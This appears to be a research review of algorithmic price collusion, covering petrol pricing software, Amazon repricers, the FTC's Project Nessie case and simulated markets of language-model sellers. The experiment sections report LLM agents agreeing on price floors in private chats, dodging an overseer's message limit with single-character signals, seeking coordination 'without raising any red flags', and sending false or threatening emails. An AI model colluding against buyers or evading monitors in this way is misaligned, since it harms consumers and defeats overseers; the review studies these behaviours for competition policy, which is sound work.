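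Petrol retailers in Melbourne relied on a platform that shared their prices. In UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, Byrne contrasts them with Australian petrol cartels of the 1990s, which needed 40 to 45 phone calls to coordinate. The larger retailers let a smaller one raise its prices late, but when the delay grew too long, the dominant retailer collapsed the price cycle. This is stronger evidence of tacit collusion than a high margin, because a seller was punished for departing from the pattern. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol firms that spent three years making offers and counteroffers through their prices, with several kinds of price war, before they settled on a stable arrangement.

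### Pricing software at German petrol stations

People set the prices in Perth, but many German petrol stations began using software to set theirs in the late 2010s, before language models could plausibly have done it. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied the software's effect on margins in a 2020 working paper. No public record showed which stations used it, so they looked for stations whose pricing behaviour changed abruptly around the time the software was spreading.

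Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager might buy it because nearby competition is about to change. To reduce this problem, the study used adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which depend less on conditions around any one station.

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station with no nearby competitor | None |
| Two stations, one of which adopts | None |
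| Two stations, both of which adopt | Up 28 percent |

The later version of the study, which Harrington (2024) quotes, reports the same pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted the software.

The first row is the best evidence against the innocent explanations. If the software only forecast demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors, but those stations gained nothing. Changes in common costs should also have affected the margins of single adopters. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, point out that one firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices without coordination. If that had happened here, the second row should show an increase.

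The study does not show what the programs were doing. They might have learned to punish price cuts, or they might have reacted to each other so quickly that neither station could gain by cutting its price. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, also raise the possibility that rivals were coordinating through a shared software supplier. The margins alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart, and any error in guessing which stations had adopted the software would make the comparison less clear.

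### Amazon sellers that reset their prices

On Amazon, independent sellers often offer the same product and use programs called repricers to adjust their prices. A simple repricer charges slightly less than the cheapest rival. Two of them will undercut each other until one reaches the lowest price its owner allows. Software suppliers therefore added a "reset" that regularly raises the price, and they hope the other sellers will follow.

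Musolff found in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* that sellers that started using a repricer cut their own prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by almost 10 percent. When a seller adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4 percent. If both effects applied to the same product, buyers would pay about what they had paid before anyone automated. The two estimates come from different sets of products, though, so this is only a rough comparison.

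Costs are an unlikely explanation, because the exact timing of resets was close to random. Resets probably work through price matching. A rival programmed to stay one cent below the cheapest other offer will raise its price automatically when that offer goes up. With many sellers, another low offer usually remains, so the rival's program doesn't raise its price. This may be why Musolff found the effect in markets with few competitors.

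The signal can work even if the rival's owner neither notices nor understands it, so the seller does not face the doubt that may have caused groups of three or four students to fail in the laboratory. The seller can also keep the cost of resetting low by doing it when few customers are buying, as the airlines did with their weekend fares.

Whether this counts as collusion is less clear. Prices that fall step by step and then jump also appear in older models of competition, in which a seller raises its price because undercutting is no longer profitable. Musolff's data fit better with a model in which each seller picks a program and lets it run. In that model, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price, so prices could rise significantly if resetting spread. Resetting was still rare in Musolff's data, even among products with at least one automated seller.

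The Sling, a competition policy publication, quotes suppliers of repricing software that openly promise to "avoid price wars" and "look to raise prices 24/7" once a client has won the Buy Box, the default offer on Amazon's product page. It finds no obvious sharing of sensitive data between the sellers using the software.

### Project Nessie

Amazon also sells products itself, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses it of using software to lead other shops' prices upwards. The FTC's *Complaint* (2023) alleges that in the early 2010s Amazon began testing whether other online shops' pricing programs followed its prices. According to an internal document, "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price".

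Amazon then built an algorithm, code-named Project Nessie, to predict for each product whether the cheapest competing shop would follow a price rise. According to the complaint, it worked as follows:

1. Amazon raised the price of products where it expected rivals to follow.
2. It accepted being more expensive for a while, because rivals often took time to respond. It considered this worthwhile if they followed at least 20 percent of the time.
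3. When a rival had followed, Amazon kept the higher price.

The FTC says that Amazon used Nessie to price more than 8 million purchased items in April 2018 alone, and that Amazon itself calculated the extra profit for 2016 to 2018 at over $1 billion. That figure excludes any amount customers overpaid at the other shops. Amazon switched Nessie off during the holiday season and its Prime Day sales, and paused it in 2019. The FTC alleges that Amazon wanted to avoid public attention.

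Amazon replied that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, which it said it had stopped using years ago (Insurance Journal, 2023). The company said the tool was meant to keep its price matching from pushing prices unsustainably low. Software that matches the lowest price does have this problem, as the undercutting repricers show. A tool built to correct it would also raise prices and check whether rivals followed.

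The two accounts differ on where prices started. The FTC says that Amazon was already making a profit on the products whose prices it raised, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that Nessie corrected unsustainably low prices. Amazon repeatedly switched Nessie off, and its records could show what happened each time. If rivals' prices fell each time while costs stayed the same, Nessie had probably been keeping those prices up. The holiday pauses would be poor tests, because demand and discounts change then anyway.

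Even if the FTC is right about the facts, Nessie may not have been tacit collusion in the strict sense. The other shops might have run programs that copied Amazon's prices without expecting any reward or punishment. This is close to the harm that MacKay and Weinstein describe, in which one firm's better algorithm is enough to raise prices.

No court has yet decided whether the allegation is true. Fortune (2024) reported in October that Judge John Chun had let the FTC's case proceed but dismissed some of the states' claims. In March 2025 he also dismissed New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's consumer-protection claims about Nessie because he considered Amazon's statements about low prices too vague to be misleading, according to MLex's *Amazon wins narrowing of US state claims over 'Project Nessie' pricing algorithms* (2025). *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) reports that Amazon and the FTC answered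 each other's last major pretrial requests on November 25, 2026. The judge is due to start hearing the wider case, without a jury, on March 29, 2027. That date may slip, since Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether a delay in a separate California trial should push it back.

### Language models that set real prices

Much less is known about language models in real markets. Companies report using generative AI for pricing, including the airlines and the marketplace that Fish and colleagues list. These reports do not establish that an LLM agent sets the prices, because a language model might summarise market data for a manager or write the rules for a conventional repricer, and "generative AI" can refer to a system trained on prices instead of text. Suppliers advertise repricers that use anything from fixed rules to self-learning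 AI, but it is not possible to tell from the advertising which method produced a particular price.

As of late 2026, there seems to be no published field study that measures how prices change when competing sellers let language models set their prices. Recent work on real markets concerns other software. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) uses Amazon data to study learning algorithms that choose both prices and advertising. For products that take buyers a lot of time or effort to search for, prices were lower where algorithms were used more, so we can't assume how automation affects prices even for older programs.

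The German study would be harder to repeat with language models. Assad and colleagues could look for an abrupt change when stations moved from manual pricing to software. An online seller that replaces a repricer with a language model may already change its prices many times a day, so the switch might not cause an abrupt change. Sellers can also change the model or its instructions without telling anyone, so it would be hard to follow one pricing agent for as long as Byrne and de Roos followed BP.

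## Language-model sellers with and without a message channel

In a simulated market, researchers can turn a message channel between sellers on or off while keeping everything else the same. Several groups have done this with language models, with mixed results.

### Matching prices to the penny

Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. Every agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other over a private back-channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors.

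When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion. It may be, but equal prices don't establish it, because competition between sellers with equal costs also produces equal prices. If the products were identical and buyers always chose the cheapest, competition would push every seller down to 10.00 or 10.01. Anthropic doesn't report the price levels, so the agents could have been matching each other at 10.01 or at 18.00. It also doesn't report the number of runs without messages.

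A price above 10 would not settle the question either, because the competitive price is above cost when some buyers prefer one seller to another, as in Lee's market. The useful comparison is with the competitive price given the demand these agents faced.

Anthropic's other experiments suggest another explanation for matching prices. Agents built on the same model often make the same choice without coordinating. When 30 agents started work on a computer game, 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Sellers with the same model, cost and instructions might likewise set the same price even if they ignored each other.

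Three measurements would help to separate these explanations:

| Measurement | Competition | Same model, same answer | Tacit collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price level | Close to the competitive price | Could be anywhere | Well above the competitive price |
| Hide the listings board | Prices stay near the competitive level | Prices still match | Prices drift apart or fall |
| Force one agent to cut its price for a few rounds | Rivals cut only as far as pays in that round | No reaction | Rivals cut further, or stay low after the agent has gone back up |

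It would also help to know whether the silent agents had talked before, since an earlier conversation can keep prices high after it ends, as it did among human sellers.

The back-channel result makes collusion more plausible, since these agents could clearly identify what they would gain from high prices. But the listings-board result, as published, doesn't replace the three tests, though it is a good reason to run them.

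### Switching the chat off partway

An earlier experiment did report its prices. Han, Wu and Xiao (2023), in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*, had two GPT-4 agents sell competing products that cost 2 each to supply. Each seller's sales were

1,400 − 200 × its own price + 100 × its rival's price

which gives a competitive price of 6 and a monopoly price of 8. The agents saw both sellers' prices for the last 20 rounds and rewrote their strategies every 20 rounds.

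Without chat, prices settled at around 7, and the agents took over 300 rounds to reach a stable price between 6 and 8. With chat, they did so within 50 rounds, and after 1,000 rounds prices were very close to 8. Han and colleagues then continued the chat run from round 400 for another 200 rounds without chat, and prices stabilized. *Shall We Team Up* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports prices between 7 and 8 after chat was cut off.

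Under the demand formula, each seller earns 3,200 when both charge 6, 3,500 when both charge 7 and 3,600 when both charge 8. The collusion index at a price of 7 is therefore 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75. Agents that had never talked already captured three quarters of the gain from collusion, so closing the chat could remove only the remaining quarter.

This market makes silent collusion fairly easy, because undercutting isn't very tempting. If both sellers charge 8, the best available cut is to 6.50, which raises the cheater's profit by 12.5 percent. In Lee's four-seller market, the best cut raises it by 77 percent. Han and colleagues also tested identical products, where undercutting is much more tempting, and two silent agents ended up pricing only slightly above cost. That was a single run with a model from March 2023, but it is a reason not to assume that Anthropic's silent agents were far above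 10.

Neves and Bussmann (2026), who work at Brazil's competition authority, used the same market in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* and got nearly the opposite result. They tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Sabiá-3, a Brazilian model. In the runs below, the instructions encouraged the agents to explore different prices. The collusion index is based on the sellers' average profits.

| Model and language | Median prices without chat | Median prices with chat | Index without chat | Index with chat |
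|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | 7.30 and 7.30 | 6.79 and 6.82 | 0.43 | −0.29 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | 8.30 and 8.30 | 4.95 and 5.44 | 0.89 | −1.18 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | 7.01 and 8.90 | 7.02 and 7.21 | 0.28 | −0.25 |

Five of the six sellers charged less when they could send each other messages, and all six earned less than the 3,200 they would have earned under ordinary competition. Two Gemini agents did agree in round 17 to raise prices by 0.05 to 0.10 at a time. In later rounds they repeatedly discussed tacit collusion while assuring each other that they would not collude explicitly. Neves and Bussmann think this caution slowed the rise in prices, which took about 150 rounds to exceed the competitive level.

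Chance is another possible reason. Neves and Bussmann present "representative" runs rather than averages over many, so they can't show how much results vary between runs of the same set-up. Also, every agent they tested with chat was told to explore. That instruction may make it harder for agents to keep to an agreed price, and we don't know what effect chat would have had without it.

### Auctions in which the buyers can refuse

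In these two-seller markets, a formula stands in for the buyers. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) used language models as both buyers and sellers in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*. Five sellers, each with a cost of 80 per lot of metal, faced five buyers who valued a lot at 100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. Sellers set asking prices and buyers submitted bids. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each matched pair traded halfway between the two prices if the bid was at least as high as the ask.

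All the agents in the main comparison ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, and in another ten, sellers could not send messages. Sellers saw each other's asking prices in all twenty sessions. With messages, they kept their asks above 90, which Agrawal and colleagues treat as the competitive price, and their asks became more alike over time. Without messages, they asked more than 90 only in the first ten rounds. Those early high asks partly reflect the design, because every session opened with random asks between 95 and 100.

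Two further variations put pressure on sellers that could send messages. In one, the company's chief executive threatened to decommission a seller that didn't keep its margins healthy. In the other, an overseer read the messages and, if it found strong signs of collusion, permanently limited messages to five characters.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 | 613 |
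| Messages | 90.52 | 451 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 | 365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | 96.26 | 378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 | 450 |

Messages raised the average trade price by less than 3, and the uncertainty ranges for the two figures overlap, so the evidence from asking prices is stronger than that from trades. Surprisingly, the sellers who could send messages earned less than the silent sellers. They held out for high prices, which buyers often declined. Dividing total profit by the average profit per lot suggests that they sold roughly 40 of a possible 150 lots, compared with roughly 80 for the silent sellers.

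The overseer's limit only partly removed the channel. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate by sending a single "~" or "↓", or the word "wait". Prices were lower with the overseer, but the sellers had also been warned that they could lose their licences, and the warning may have lowered prices more than the limit did. When the chief executive was also pressing for higher margins, the overseer made almost no difference to prices.

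The benchmark of 90 is a problem because it is just the midpoint of a wide range of prices that would clear the market. At any price between 80 and 100, five buyers want a lot and five sellers want to supply one. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, points out that a seller limited to one lot gains nothing by undercutting. Messages in this auction probably helped the sellers bargain as a group against the buyers, but the results can't show whether messages stop sellers from taking each other's customers.

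Cahyono ran a small pilot in the same market with a much newer model, GPT-6-Luna. In all five sessions, the five sellers matched each other's asking prices every hour. After 20 hours, one session was trading at 97.13 and the others between 86.68 and 90.50. Cahyono then wiped the sellers' memories and chat and continued each session. The sellers read the public record of trades and carried on at the last price. They therefore matched prices perfectly through a public record at low prices as well as high ones, which is the doubt about Anthropic's listings board.

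Another auction study, *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, appeared on the forum LessWrong. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and could send messages. They saw past trades but not each other's current bids. OpenAI's o3 model read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19 percent for Grok 3 Beta to 75 percent for Grok 4. All 13 models sometimes proposed price floors or took turns winning.

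The main results cover only games with chat and include no competitive price for comparison, so they can't show whether the chat raised prices. The scoring is also questionable because o3 was both the judge and one of the 13 models judged.

The study gives a few examples from games in which sellers could not message each other. Some sellers made deals with buyers instead. Claude Opus 4 asked 40 and had a buyer bid 64, so the two were matched and traded at 52. The o3 judge gave this a 9, but it is not a cartel of sellers, because a low ask takes business away from other sellers and most trade involves an agreement between one buyer and one seller. The example does show that agents who lose one channel will look for another, even if the new one serves a different purpose.

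### Why silence lowers prices in some markets and not in others

| Experiment | Sellers | Market | Length | Prices without messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 to 8 | Sellers set prices | Not reported | Identical, level not reported |
| Han and colleagues; Wu and colleagues | 2 | Different products, buyers follow a formula | Hundreds of rounds, no announced end | Still well above competitive |
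| Neves and Bussmann | 2 | Same as above | Hundreds of rounds | Mostly higher than with chat |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 5 | One lot each, buyers can hold out | 30 rounds, known end | Fell to the benchmark or below |

The market rules are probably the main reason the results differ. Two sellers with different products each lose few customers by charging more, and when a formula sets demand, no buyer can hold out for a better offer. Agrawal's sellers faced buyers who could wait, and they lowered their prices when they had no message channel for encouraging each other to hold firm.

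In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, increasing the number of sellers from two to five delayed and weakened silent collusion, and with five it did not take hold during the experiment. If Anthropic's groups of eight did keep prices high silently, that would differ considerably from this pattern.

The deadline is a less convincing explanation. Agrawal's agents knew that the market would close after 30 rounds. In theory this undermines retaliation, because nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, which weakens the threat in the round before, and so on back to the first. But an agent that doesn't reason that far ahead should cut its price only near the end, and these sellers had lowered their asks by about round 10.

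Newer models may also behave differently from the start. Cahyono tried GPT-6-Luna without chat in the two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used, and fresh agents opened above the monopoly price. Removing messages can't return such agents to competitive prices if they didn't start with them. The experiments with a chat line used models from 2023 to 2026 in different markets, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement in results comes from the models.

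Sellers could see their rivals' past prices in all four experiments in the table, so visibility explains little of the difference between the results. Hiding those prices is often the stronger remedy in theory, but none of the experiments tested it. The experiments also differ in how they removed messages. Han and colleagues closed a chat that the agents had already used, whereas Agrawal and colleagues compared sellers that could talk with sellers that never could. Banning messages between agents already in use in a marketplace matches the first case, and the human and GPT-4 results both suggest that prices will stay high for some time after such a ban.

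### No test yet of public announcements

As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have compared a public announcement channel with a private chat for language-model sellers. In Agrawal's study, messages went to every seller but not to the buyers, so the channel was a private group chat. In the LessWrong auction, agents could send both broadcasts and private messages, but the study doesn't separate their effects.

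*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The agents could see each other's prices and send private emails, but could not broadcast messages. Of their 2,583 emails, 12.6 percent contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt to collude, and false claims were the most common. One agent proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. An agent that receives such a proposal has some reason to doubt the sender, so it would be useful to know whether a public promise is more believable.

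Harrington and colleagues compared silence, price announcements and chat in an experiment with students, and the same design would suit agents. Researchers could add free-text announcements, so that a seller could promise to match a rival's increase, and let buyers read them. The result is hard to predict, because announcements may work better among copies of one model than they did among students, but agents may also be more guarded in public. In a private chat, one of Neves and Bussmann's Gemini agents wrote that sharing prices could look like collusion and asked its rival for a way to coordinate "without raising any red flags".

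## Language-model sellers that see only prices and sales

Agents that see only prices and their own sales often end up charging well above the competitive price. Researchers have varied the instructions, the models, the number of sellers and, in a few cases, whether the agents could see rivals' prices.

### How a few words changed the price

Most of this work builds on the experiment by Fish and colleagues. In each run, two GPT-4 agents competed for 300 rounds in the two-seller version of Lee's market. The experiment tested two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to put long-run profit first and to explore different pricing strategies. One added that the agent should "not take actions which undermine profitability". The other allowed risky exploration and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

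Prices were above the competitive level with both wordings. With the profit-focused wording, they were much higher, sometimes even above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The hint about lower prices added no information, because agents without it gave the right answer when asked. It probably changed what they paid attention to. Garra (2026) found the same effect of wording with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, although prices and profits were further from monopoly levels. Fish and colleagues report that their main results also hold with the much newer GPT-5.2.

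Fish and colleagues searched the agents' written plans to find out why the agents kept prices high. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. Agents with the profit-focused wording wrote 60 percent of the 221.

They then tested whether such a thought affects the price. They rewound each run to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and had the model choose again. Prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038, so erasing the notes cannot explain both results. This is good evidence that a plan to avoid price wars raises an agent's price, but the effect is small, at about 4 percent of the 0.925 gap between cost and the monopoly price.

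### Four models in one market

Lee used the cheapest model from each of four companies: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. The four sellers in a market ran on one model, on two models with two sellers each, or on all four, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. That gives 11 combinations, and Lee ran each 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table covers the last 50 rounds. A run counts as settled if prices changed in no more than five of those rounds.

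| Models in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 |
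| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 |

GPT sellers captured none of the collusive profit, but they weren't competing. In 14 of their 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, where most buyers buy nothing. Buyers were worse off than under a monopoly. DeepSeek's average of 0.24 is also misleading, because half of its runs ended near the competitive price and the other half between 1.60 and 2.20.

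The differences begin in the first round, when the sellers have no history. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. DeepSeek sellers averaged 2.74 and GPT sellers 1.87, both with a wide spread. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds as sellers reacted to cheaper rivals. After that, Gemini and Claude sellers almost stopped adjusting, and prices usually stayed at the level they had reached. Gemini sellers changed their price in half of the early rounds but only 8 percent of the later ones. For Claude sellers, the share fell from 27 to 3 percent.

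Gemini therefore leads in a limited sense. It lowers its price, but it starts and ends with the highest price, which raises the price at which the other sellers settle. DeepSeek sellers had an index of 0.24 among themselves and 0.87 when they shared a market with Gemini.

The partners also profit more than Gemini does. In that shared market, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Under the demand formula, a seller whose price is 0.06 lower gets about 27 percent more customers. Gemini sellers could have closed the gap, but after round 30 they responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 22 percent of the time. Across all the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

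GPT kept making small moves towards its rivals' prices, and the rivals responded to each move. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep almost any market from settling. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of 120 without it.

### More sellers, and less similar ones

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* finds that extra sellers weaken silent collusion, which seems to conflict with the high prices in some of Lee's four-seller markets. The study used groups of two to five agents running a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and tested each group size ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. Prices were 22 percent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 percent with three, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five.

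All four percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers join, so the published figures understate how far the larger groups' prices were above it. The demand formula gives the correct competitive price for each group. The index in the table assumes that all sellers charge the average price.

| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price reached | Published elevation | Elevation over the group's own competitive price | Collusion index |
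|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.91 |
| Three | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| Four | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.57 |
| Five | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.36 |

The figure for five sellers is the lowest price that any of them charged in the last round, so even 15 percent is probably too low. Adding a fourth and a fifth seller reduced prices, but not to the competitive level. The three sellers may have charged exactly the monopoly price by chance, since that price is 2.00, a round number that agents might choose anyway.

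The two studies mostly agree when the right benchmarks are used. Four DeepSeek-R1 agents reached an index of 0.57, within the range of −0.15 to 0.79 that Lee found for other models. Lee's range is wider than the whole range in this table. The number of sellers affects the index for a given model, but the choice of model can affect it more.

A third study, *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), used a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets all the buyers. Four agents running on Gemini 3 Flash all held the highest price buyers would pay from round 74 on, while three such agents kept undercutting each other and resetting their prices. Each result comes from a single run, so the comparison doesn't show that four sellers collude better than three. Still, the four agents' result contrasts with Fonseca and Normann's similar market,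 where groups of four students who didn't communicate stayed close to the competitive price.

Lee's mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a difference that chance could easily explain. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the seven mixtures differed significantly from its component models on Lee's main test, although the market with all four models differed significantly on a second test. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that pairing a 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one hardly changed prices, which were 21 percent above the competitive level instead of 22.

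Prices were much lower in other pairings. When an LLM agent faced one of the older self-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied, prices were only 2 to 8 percent above the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues paired an LLM agent with each of six conventional learning algorithms in the two-seller market. The LLM agent's price was between 4 and 57 percent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price, compared with roughly all the way against another LLM agent. Pairing a patient agent with one told to care only about immediate profit also lowered prices, leaving the patient agent's price 10 percent above the competitive level.

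Each low-price pairing includes a model that keeps changing its price or keeps undercutting its competitor. Gemini and Claude come from different companies, but both settle at a high price, and pairing them produced the most profitable market in Lee's study. A rule that required competitors to use different vendors' models could therefore still pair two models that settle at high prices.

### Coordination, slow learning or habit

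Researchers disagree on whether such prices are tacit collusion in the strict sense. The agents might instead have stopped experimenting too early, or they might tend to name certain prices. Lee traces the dispute to older self-learning programs. Abada and Lambin, and separately den Boer and colleagues, showed that these programs can look collusive just because they experiment too little.

Four of Lee's 20 Gemini markets are clear cases of too little exploration. In these markets, all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning 0.034 each per round. A seller that cut its price to about 1.79 would have earned 0.54, sixteen times as much. Even if its rivals had responded with permanent competition, it would have earned 0.0815, more than twice what it earned at 3.00, so fear of a price war can't justify staying there. The agents nevertheless described their pricing as a stable cooperative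 equilibrium.

At more profitable prices, retaliation is possible but seems mild. After round 30, Claude sellers responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only 18 percent of the time, and Gemini sellers 22 percent. With three rivals, there might still be about an even chance that at least one responds.

Fish and colleagues used a regression to estimate how agents in their two-seller market responded to a rival's price. When the rival's price was 0.10 lower, a profit-focused agent's next price was about 0.01 lower. If the rival kept its price at that lower level, the agent's price would eventually be about 0.02 lower. Under the market's demand formula, two perfectly patient sellers who each expected exactly this response would settle at about 1.56, far below the monopoly price of 1.93. The measured retaliation is therefore too weak to explain near-monopoly prices by itself. But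 the regression mostly reflects ordinary small price changes, and a sudden large cut might provoke a much stronger reaction.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also reports evidence against pure habit. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents with a discount factor of zero settled at 1.47, the competitive price, while two with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at 1.80. The model can evidently find the competitive price, and it charges more when future profits count, as the theory of tacit collusion predicts. The evidence from GPT-5 mini is less clear. With a discount factor of zero, its agents went down to 1.05, far below the price that would have maximised their immediate profit. They seem to have taken the instruction too far rather than worked out the best price.

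The agents' written reasons are not enough to establish whether they colluded. Lee's DeepSeek agents described their final price as tacit collusion both when it was high and when it was near the competitive level. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026; a different Lee) compared the stated reasoning of nine models with their pricing in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model's stated intentions to cooperate were accurate, but its stated reasoning did not match how it set prices. The model whose stated reasoning best matched its pricing also kept prices above the competitive level.

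A high opening price and an early stop explain most of what happened in Lee's Gemini and Claude markets. Concern about rivals' reactions clearly contributes to the DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 agents' price increase, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of it. Forcing one agent to cut its price would test this more directly, as it would for Anthropic's agents. Bichler and colleagues say a similar test is needed before anyone can call their high prices an equilibrium, and they avoid the word "collusion".

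### What happened when agents saw less

If prices depended only on a model's habits, the presentation of the market data shouldn't matter. Bichler and colleagues tested this in the two-seller market with Gemini 3 Flash. They started with agents like those of Fish and colleagues, which see a table of the last 100 rounds, including the rival's prices, and choose a price each round. Then they changed one or more features at a time and ran each version five times. The index in the table is calculated from the average profits they report.

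| What changed | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Agent gives probabilities for 21 possible prices instead of one price | 1.94 | 0.97 |
| Rival's prices hidden | 1.73 | 0.65 |
| Summary instead of the round-by-round table | 1.71 | 0.65 |
| Summary, and rival's prices hidden | 1.61 | 0.41 |
| Summary, rival's prices hidden, probabilities instead of one price | 1.59 | 0.34 |
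| The same, with a decision only every 50 rounds | 1.53 | 0.19 |

The summary lists each price the agent has tried, with its average sales and profit at that price, but leaves out most of the order of events. An agent can learn that 1.70 earned more than 1.90, but it can't easily see that its rival cut prices right after the agent did. This may be why the summary lowered prices even when it included information on the rival. Agents given a shorter table instead, with only the last five rounds in order and the rival's prices, stayed at the monopoly level or slightly above.

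The summary was also the more reliable of the two restrictions, lowering the price in all five runs. Hiding the rival's prices brought the price most of the way down to the competitive level in some runs, but in one run the price stayed as high as it was with unrestricted agents.

The contrast was sharper in the winner-takes-all market, where a unit costs sellers 0.10 and buyers pay up to 0.36. Agents with the full table charged 0.32 on average, which left buyers 15 percent of the total gains from trade. Agents that had only summaries of their own results, and set probabilities every 25 or 50 rounds, charged 0.11, which left buyers 95 percent. Both groups used the same model, so habit alone can't explain the difference.

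Restricting one seller can have a different effect when its rival is unrestricted. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had the full table with one that saw a summary and set probabilities each round. When the second agent also saw its rival's prices, the first kept its price at the ceiling of 0.36. The second matched that price in two thirds of the last 100 rounds and priced one small step lower in the rest, winning every buyer in those rounds. The market price averaged 0.356.

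When the second agent couldn't see its rival's prices, it still raised its own because it kept selling at high prices. The first agent would charge a high price, lose its customers, briefly undercut its rival to win them back and then return to the high price. Bichler and colleagues call this pattern "anchor-and-harvest". The market price averaged 0.26, lower than before but far above cost. The seller that followed earned more than the seller holding up the price in both cases, taking 66 percent of the profit when prices were visible and 71 percent when they were hidden.

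The next table lists the comparisons in which the main change was hiding rivals' prices. The rows on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini come from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, and the rest come from Bichler and colleagues, who used Gemini 3 Flash. In the last three rows, the cheapest seller gets all the buyers and one agent always has the full table.

| Sellers | Who could not see rivals' prices | Price when visible | Price when hidden | Change | Runs of each |
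|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two DeepSeek-R1 agents | One | 1.80 | 1.58 | −12% | 10 |
| Two GPT-5 mini agents | One | 2.31 | 2.09 | −10% | 5 |
| Two GPT-5 mini agents with an instruction not to collude | One | 1.04 | 1.44 | +38% | 5 |
| Two Gemini agents with a full table | Both | 1.91 | 1.73 | −9% | 5 |
| Two Gemini agents with a summary | Both | 1.71 | 1.61 | −6% | 5 |
| Full-table agent and a summary agent that sets probabilities | The summary agent | 0.356 | 0.260 | −27% | 1 |
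| Full-table agent and a summary agent that sets one price | The summary agent | 0.279 | 0.254 | −9% | 1 |
| Full-table agent and two summary agents that set probabilities | The summary agents | 0.118 | 0.112 | −5% | 1 |

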